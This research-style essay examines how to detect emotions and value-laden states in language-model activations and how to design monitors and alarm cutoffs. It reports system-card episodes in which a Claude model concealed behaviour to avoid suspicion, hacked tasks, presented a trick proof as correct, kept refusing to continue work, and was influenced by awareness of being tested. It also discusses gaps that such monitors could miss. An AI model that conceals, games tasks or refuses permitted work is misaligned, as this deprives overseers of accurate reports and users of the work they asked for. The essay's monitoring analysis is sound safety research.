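Dooms and Gauderis extracted subspaces from the trained weights alone. When they projected inputs onto these subspaces, the first digits of years formed an off-centre circle, shades of meaning of "new" a triangle, and subordinating conjunctions a cluster. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (Dooms, Wiggins and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up on the language model Qwen 3.5, describes a latent for words related to the United States whose inputs formed visible clusters. Autoencoders with different geometric assumptions recovered the same subspaces but different latents, so the subspaces are the more trustworthy result.

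The method can reveal either structure, but only to someone who inspects the projected inputs. A latent's value alone may not distinguish them, because x² + y² equals 1 everywhere on a circle of radius 1, whether the projected inputs sit at a few points or spread all the way around. Quadratic latents also give x and −x the same value, so if joy and misery were exact opposites around zero, a latent for that axis would measure emotional intensity rather than valence.

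### Comparing named shapes

Supervised multidimensional scaling needs labels, and the researcher must also list the candidate shapes. Each shape comes with a rule for the distance dᵢⱼ between texts i and j. On a line it is the difference between their labels, and on a circle it is the length of the chord. For clusters, it is 0 if the labels are the same and 1 if they differ. The method looks for a linear projection W that reproduces these distances:

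minimise  Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − dᵢⱼ²)².

It then measures the misfit, called stress, on texts left out of the fitting, and the shape with the lowest stress wins.

In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compared seven shapes in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They gave the models short passages about when people did things, followed by a question. Dates generally fitted a circle best when the question was who did something first, and clusters best when it was who was born in a particular season. Scores for different shapes were often close, so the researchers resampled the data many times before choosing a winner. Randomised labels gave a poor fit, which suggests that the method doesn't just find whatever shape is being tested.

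The seasons result showed clusters even though the dates covered the whole year without gaps. A model might likewise represent distress as a continuum when judging how upset someone is, and as clusters when it has to name an emotion. But the seasons question named a season, so the clusters in that result may partly reflect the words "spring" and "autumn" in the prompt.

A best fit for the cluster hypothesis is also weaker evidence of gaps than it seems. All seven shapes place texts with the same label at the same point. With four labels, the line hypothesis therefore predicts four tight groups, as the cluster hypothesis does, and the two differ only in how the groups are spaced. The main analysis also used three dimensions, which can hold at most four equally distant points, and placing six basic emotions equally far apart would take five dimensions.

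### Would these methods find a continuum in clustered data?

Suppose emotional states lie on a circle of radius 1, either spread evenly around it or gathered in six clusters. The cluster centres are 60° apart, and the states in each cluster have a standard deviation of 10° around its centre. An SAE has six latents, one pointing at each centre, and for each state only the nearest latent is active.

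| Measurement | Even ring | Six clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Variance along each axis | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Variance that a two-dimensional block can explain | 100% | 100% |
| Value of the quadratic latent x² + y² | 1 | 1 |
| Share of states for which each SAE latent is on | 17% | 17% |
| Share of states within 10° of a midpoint between centres | 33% | 5% |

The ring and the clusters have the same on–off patterns, so they also have the same Ising couplings. They differ only in the last row, and the couplings, the block's accuracy and the quadratic latent do not measure that difference.

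Something similar seems to have happened with the days of the week, a standard example of a circular manifold. The usual evidence is a curve fitted through seven averages, one for each day. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) points out that such a curve can hide clumps among individual tokens. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested the spaces between the days, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations around the ring at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and quickly in between. When they did so at layer 28, it changed more smoothly. Earlier steering experiments may therefore have found smooth results because they intervened close to the output, where changing an activation's position changes word probabilities almost directly.

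Gupta and colleagues then looked for inputs whose activations would fall between days. Mentioning a time of day shifted the activations by at most 6.3° around the ring, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Steering the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time by about a minute, whereas steering equally far in another direction changed it by one to two hours. Sentences that were ambiguous between two days moved activations towards the centre of the ring rather than around it.

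The clusters for the days of the week were not visible at first in 32,799 excerpts of web text. Assuming equal scatter in all directions, neighbouring days were about 2.0 standard deviations apart, roughly the distance at which two equal groups begin to show separate peaks. The researchers then substituted each of the seven days into every excerpt and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This removed the shift that the context gives to every day and increased the separation to about 5.5 standard deviations.

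This is good evidence that a smooth curve can run through clustered data, but it doesn't show that emotions are clustered. There are only seven days, and the researchers read most of these activations at the name of the day. A passage can express fear without naming it. The researchers limit their claim to weekdays and leave concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, for future work.

### A fair comparison

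Bhalla and colleagues, Fel and colleagues, and Jerpelea and Ananthram used artificial data that contained lines and curved shapes but no clusters. Their tests therefore measure how well a method recovers a real continuum, but not how often it finds one where none exists.

Taxometric researchers simulate both categorical and dimensional data to guard against this kind of error. In *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms*, for example, the researchers built a categorical and a dimensional population of 100,000 cases each, matching the skew and correlations of the real data. They drew 100 samples from each population, of the same size as the real sample, and ran the same procedures on all of them. The comparison index is

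CCFI = FitDim / (FitDim + FitCat),

where FitDim and FitCat are the typical distances between the real curve and the simulated dimensional and categorical curves. If the distances are 0.02 and 0.06, the index is 0.25, which favours a continuum. *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits* treats values from 0.4 to 0.6 as ambiguous.

The same approach could work for activation vectors. Researchers would choose a subspace, perhaps a block or the span of several emotion vectors built from separate texts, and create two artificial datasets in it. One would contain a continuum and the other would contain clusters, but both would have the same number of passages, variance in each direction and share of neutral text. The researchers would add each dataset to real activations from unemotional passages to include realistic interference and shifts from context. They would then run the whole method, including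 any SAE training, on each dataset, and repeat this with clusters 2, 3 and 4 standard deviations apart.

If a method gives the same output for both datasets, its output for real activations can't show which structure they have. If the outputs differ, an index like the CCFI can measure which one the real activations resemble more. A third dataset should contain a continuum with crowded regions, as Scherer's idea of "modal" emotions would predict, because a comparison with only two models could misclassify that structure.

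The real passages would still have to include mild and mixed cases. If the activations came only from stories of terror and calm, a continuum could look categorical, as it did with the merged samples in Toffalini and colleagues' simulations.

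## What should a monitor for value-laden states measure?

A monitor reads a model's activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when a quantity computed from them passes a cutoff. Engineers can build one without knowing whether fear or desperation forms a cluster in the model. But if the state varies continuously, the quantity they choose determines which cases the monitor misses.

### Missing part of a range or a whole dimension

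Suppose the intensity of fear in a model's activations is uniformly distributed from 0 to 1, and cases above 0.6 matter. An SAE divides the range equally among five latents, and an engineer monitors the one that covers 0.8 to 1.0 because its examples are the most frightening. That latent catches half of the cases that matter. If the engineer doubles the dictionary and again picks the top latent, it will cover 0.9 to 1.0 and catch only a quarter. A noiseless measurement along the whole axis, with a cutoff at 0.6, would catch all of them.

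The engineer might not notice the loss. Neither latent gives false alarms, and the narrower one may seem better because its examples look more alike. Only a test on known cases of moderate fear would reveal the problem. Feature absorption can cause further misses, because a broad latent may stay at zero when a narrower one covers the same text. Monitoring all the latents between 0.6 and 1.0 together would solve the problem in this example, but the engineer would have to identify them, and current methods for grouping latents are unreliable.

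A real reading of the axis would contain noise. If its error had a standard deviation of 0.1, a cutoff at 0.6 would catch about 90% of the cases that matter and wrongly flag about 7% of the rest. Most mistakes would involve cases close to the cutoff, whereas the narrower latent misses every case from 0.6 to 0.9.

A monitor that reads only a few broad axes can fail in the opposite way. Suppose two states both have a valence of −0.7 and an arousal of 0.8, but one leads a model to cut corners and the other leads it to check its work. Even precise measurements of valence and arousal can't distinguish these states, so a monitor that reads only those axes must flag both or neither. If it flags both and the harmful state accounts for one in ten of these readings, nine in ten of these alarms will be false. In Claude, "desperate" and "nervous" may be such a pair, since both are unpleasant and high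 in arousal but seem to affect blackmail differently.

Peiris points out that a monitor with 171 emotion vectors can't detect anything perpendicular to all of them. The system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes two episodes of concealment, including one in which the model widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. For these episodes, the card reports activity in SAE latents for concealment and avoiding suspicion, but gives no emotion readings. For episodes in which the model failed at a task and then hacked it, the card gives emotion readings but no SAE latents. Peiris proposes applying both tools to both kinds of episode. If the emotion readings stayed flat while the concealment latents were active, an emotion monitor would miss this kind of concealment.

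The card compares one latent, for unsafe and risky code, with the emotion vectors. Its cosine similarity with the ten nearest is about 0.13, so any one of them accounts for less than 2% of its squared length. This suggests that most of the latent lies outside the emotion vectors, but many vectors together could account for much more. Activations along two nearly perpendicular directions can also rise and fall together in real episodes, so running the emotion probes on those episodes would be a better test.

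### SAE latents against linear probes

An engineer with labelled examples could skip the SAE and fit a linear probe to the activation vectors. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared probes on SAE latents with classifiers on activation vectors across 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a tweet expresses happiness or a headline ran on the front page. For each task, they trained a probe on the 16 or 128 SAE latents that differed most between the two classes. They also trained five kinds of ordinary classifier, including logistic regression, on the activation vectors. Most of their results come from Gemma 2 9B.

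Kantamneni and colleagues then chose, for each task, the method that did best on validation data. When data were plentiful and balanced, they selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, which slightly lowered average performance on new examples. They expected SAEs to help more under harder conditions, so they tried training sets as small as two examples, classes of very unequal size, and randomly flipped labels. SAE probes gave no meaningful average improvement in any of these conditions.

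They also did worse when the test examples differed from the training examples. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English sentences, but only 0.64 in French translations of them. It did not activate on the French phrase at all. Its description, "mentions of living rooms", fit the English sentences but was too broad. A latent labelled "fear" could likewise miss fear in another language or style of writing.

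Which tokens a monitor reads also matters, because a sentence expressing fear may come in the middle of a long text. Researchers at Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat ordinary probes that read only the last token 19.6% of the time, compared with 2.2% when both read only the last token. When the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, the SAE probes won only 8.7% of the time.

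Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied a value-laden concept, harmful intent in users' prompts. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 unfamiliar ones. The test set included disguised harmful requests and harmless requests about harmful text, such as finding synonyms for its key words. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.999 on the test set. No single SAE latent could fit even the training examples. About 20 latents together could, but they did worse than the linear probe on the test set. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of this gap.

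Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions of the activation vectors. These probes scored 0.002 lower than probes trained on the original vectors when tested on familiar prompts, and 0.048 lower on unfamiliar ones. The SAE had therefore lost information that the probes needed, though tests on familiar prompts alone would hardly have shown it. The researchers also cite work by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which linear probes detected deception better than SAE probes did.

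Tiling could explain why one latent failed and 20 did much better, since a probe can add up latents that cover different parts of a range. But harmful intent may instead combine many concepts, such as violence and danger, or the SAE may lack some of the directions it needs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) makes missing directions more plausible, since it found that SAEs recovered only 9% of the known features in artificial data.

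None of these comparisons shows that linear probes measure intensity, because the tasks had only two classes. A probe could score every harmful prompt above every harmless one, for an AUC of 1, and still rank the harmful prompts in random order. To use a probe to measure intensity, researchers would need examples graded by severity and would have to check that its score rises with the grade.

SAEs were more useful for finding problems in the data. Smith and colleagues noticed that a latent for question marks separated their classes well, because only the harmless examples contained questions. They corrected this before comparing the methods, which probably helped the linear probe too. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent for ungrammatical text that often did not match the labels in a standard grammar dataset. By majority vote, three language models marked 25% of those labels as wrong.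 On the mislabelled examples, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression, which had learned from the faulty labels.

This may matter for emotions, whose labels are often incomplete or disputed, because SAEs are trained without labels and so can't learn their mistakes. But the latent did better only on the mislabelled examples. Across the whole test set, it was about as accurate as logistic regression. The evidence favours linear probes for monitoring states that researchers have already defined, and SAEs for looking for states or errors they hadn't thought of.

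### How Anthropic reads emotions in its models

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic measured emotions both as categories and as positions on an axis. For the categories, it averaged related emotion vectors into clusters such as sadness, joy, anger and fear. For the axis, it combined the readings of many emotion vectors according to how pleasant people would judge each emotion to be. It took some readings just before the model began its reply, where they predict the reply's emotional content, and others throughout the model's turns.

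In one test, Anthropic asked models 450 questions about their own circumstances, such as how they felt about the conversation ending. The emotion readings have no natural zero, so Anthropic subtracted the readings for simple factual questions. In most models, the questions about their circumstances produced a pattern similar to that for messages from mildly distressed users, with higher sadness and lower joy readings than for factual questions. In Mythos Preview, the sadness reading was clearly higher for the distressed users' messages than for questions about the model itself.

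Anthropic also checked whether the model represented more negative emotion than it expressed, by comparing the readings with scores another language model gave the text of its replies. The correlation was 0.46 for valence, 0.45 for depression and 0.18 for calm. Even at 0.46, one measure accounts for only about 21% of the variance in the other. The rest could be emotion that the text doesn't show, or error in either measure.

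In most of the replies with strong negative readings but low scores for expressed emotion, the model described an emotion without expressing it, which may explain some of the gap. In one, it wrote of something like resistance that was "not distress exactly". The judge gave this reply 1.2 out of 10, while the depression reading was two standard deviations above average. SAE latents for fake smiles and hidden struggles were also active in some replies, but mainly where the text discussed performing an emotion, and Anthropic found no clear sign that they reflected more than the literal topic. A monitor for hidden distress could therefore raise an alarm whenever a model discusses the subject.

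An emotion vector may also reflect the emotion of someone other than the model. Anthropic warns that its vectors respond to any character in the context, including the user. When Anthropic asked Mythos Preview which of two tasks would be more helpful to complete, the emotion most strongly correlated with the model's choices was "desperate" (0.48), probably because people in desperate situations need the most help. In Claude Opus 4.6, "enraged" correlated at 0.44 with the tasks the model preferred.

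These correlations make it harder to use spikes in "desperate" or panic vectors as an early warning of problematic behaviour, a proposal The Decoder attributes to Anthropic. Such spikes would be common when a model is helping someone in trouble, so an alarm would need to compare each reading with what is normal for that kind of task, or distinguish the model's own situation from the user's.

The task preferences also allow a rough comparison between categories and dimensions. In Mythos Preview, "awestruck" correlated with preference at 0.50 and "indifferent" at −0.61, while no model's correlation with the arousal axis exceeded 0.43. Single emotions seem to predict preferences somewhat better than the arousal axis does, but the comparison favours them because Anthropic picked the strongest correlations from a long list. To compare them fairly, researchers would choose the emotions using one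 set of tasks and test them on another.

Timing can matter as much as the choice of vector. Peiris describes an episode from the same card in which Mythos Preview tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" reading rose during its honest attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and spiked briefly when it doubted that the trick would work. "Hopeful" and "satisfied" rose as it presented an incorrect proof. A monitor that checked only the final answer would have recorded signs of contentment. One that tracked the whole episode could have flagged the rise and sudden fall in "desperate", though that reading would also fall if a model found a legitimate solution.

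Anthropic also monitors expressed emotion, using language models to classify the tone of transcripts. In deployment, negative emotion appeared in about 1–2% of cases, nearly always when the model was failing at a task. This monitoring missed cases where the model gave up on a task as too difficult and kept refusing to continue. Anthropic learned about them from its own users and believes they may be more than isolated incidents. A model can give up in a calm tone, so measuring whether it is still working would probably detect this better than measuring its emotion.

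Other system cards from 2026 take similar approaches. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 examines emotion-related features during "answer thrashing", a kind of reasoning failure. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 again attributes nearly all negative emotion in deployment to task failure.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic scored the effect of internal states on Claude Mythos 5.2's choices. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores each state from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the evidence connects the state to a concrete choice. On this measure, awareness of being tested influenced the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5.

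This scale measures a state's effect on choices as well as its strength, so a strong state that doesn't affect any choice can't score above 5. That makes sense for a safety monitor, but a score of 5 can then mean either weak evidence or a strong state with no visible effect. As cheema points out, we can also know that awareness affected a choice without knowing whether the model behaved better or worse as a result. A monitor for fear or desperation would be easier to interpret if it reported strength and effect separately.

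### Distance from a boundary as uncertainty

A classifier's boundary can be useful even if it cuts through a continuum, because a text's distance from the boundary is informative. Choi and Weber found that mislabelled comments tended to lie near the boundary between two emotions, and they used this distance to estimate whether a language model had named the right emotion.

They measured each comment's distance from the boundary in every layer, then trained a second logistic regression to turn these distances into a probability that the model's answer was correct. They adjusted the probabilities using separate comments and tested them on another set. Most of the models' answers were wrong, so the baseline always predicts "wrong".

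| Model | Baseline accuracy | Accuracy using distances | AUC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.4% | 77.6% | 0.813 | 0.011 |
| Mistral-7B | 82.2% | 85.7% | 0.871 | 0.007 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 75.6% | 80.1% | 0.822 | 0.011 |

Using the distances removed between 18% and 27% of the baseline's errors. The improvement for Mistral may be larger than it looks, because Choi and Weber's data for that model contained 5,254 correct answers and 15,216 wrong ones, which would give a baseline of about 74%.

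Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual results. If a well-calibrated method gives each of a group of answers a 30% chance of being correct, about 30% of them will be correct. The errors here are very small, but calibration alone doesn't make an estimate useful. For Gemma, giving every answer a 30.6% chance of being correct would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it wouldn't help separate correct answers from incorrect ones. The AUCs show that the distances do separate them, though far from perfectly.

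These results probably overstate how well the method would work in a monitor. For a wrong answer, the relevant boundary lies between the emotion the model named and the one people chose. A monitor would have the model's answer but not the human label, so it would have to check the boundary between the named emotion and every other one.

An emotion can also be hard to label even when it is clearly intense, as in a text midway between "terrified" and "panicked". A text that is easy to label "annoyed" may be harmless. A monitor could use distance from the boundary between two labels to decide which labels a person should check, but it would need a separate measure of intensity to decide which cases are urgent.

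### Choosing a cutoff

Even if a monitor measures intensity well, someone has to choose the cutoff. Doctors face this problem with blood pressure. The risk of heart disease and stroke rises steadily with blood pressure, and no gap separates healthy people from those with hypertension. In 2017, American heart associations lowered the cutoff for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80 because they judged that the benefits of acting earlier outweighed the drawbacks. This change alone raised the share of US adults who met the definition from about 32% to 46%. European guidelines published the next year kept the cutoff at 140/90.

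The reasoning behind such decisions can be written as a rule. Let p be the probability that a case is serious, M the cost of missing a serious case, and F the cost of a false alarm. Raising an alarm has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and staying silent has an expected cost of pM. It is therefore better to raise an alarm when

p > F / (F + M).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the monitor should flag any case with more than a 1% chance of being serious. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, because a monitor that reports 1% when the true chance is 5% will miss cases it should flag.

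The best cutoff for a reading also depends on how rare serious cases are. Suppose serious cases make up 1% of texts, and a monitor's readings average two standard deviations higher for them than for ordinary text, about the separation Hollowell found for Gemma's emotion vectors. Suppose also that the readings for both groups follow bell curves with the same spread. The table gives the best cutoff in standard deviations above the average for ordinary text.

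| Cost of a miss relative to a false alarm | Best cutoff | Serious cases caught | Ordinary texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 100 times | 1.00 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,000 times | −0.16 | 98% | 56% |

In the middle row, only about one alarm in 20 is correct, but the cutoff is still the best one for the weights given to misses and false alarms. A high rate of false alarms doesn't prove that a cutoff is wrong. It may mean that the engineers need a more accurate reading, or a quick second check so that each false alarm does less harm.

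A cutoff is easier to choose if the state forms well-separated clusters. If serious cases were six standard deviations from ordinary text instead of two, the best cutoff for any of the three cost ratios would catch more than 99% of serious cases and flag less than 1% of ordinary texts. Engineers could put the cutoff almost anywhere in the gap without having to agree on how much worse a missed case is than a false alarm. When the readings overlap heavily or form a continuum, moving the cutoff to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

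Cutoffs can also make small changes look large. If the strength of evaluation awareness followed a bell curve with the same spread in Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, a shift of 0.18 standard deviations would raise the share above the cutoff from 36% to 43%. This is only an illustration, since the actual scores may not follow a bell curve. Publishing the full distribution would let readers see how much the model had changed.

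A monitor can use a different cutoff for each action it triggers. Under the 2017 guidelines, doctors generally advised people just above the new blood pressure cutoff on diet and exercise, and prescribed drugs only if other factors put a patient at high risk. An engineer could similarly record moderate readings of desperation, send higher ones to a person for review, and pause the task only at the highest. The cutoff for pausing could be lower when the model can send email or delete files than when it is only drafting text, because a missed case would do more harm.
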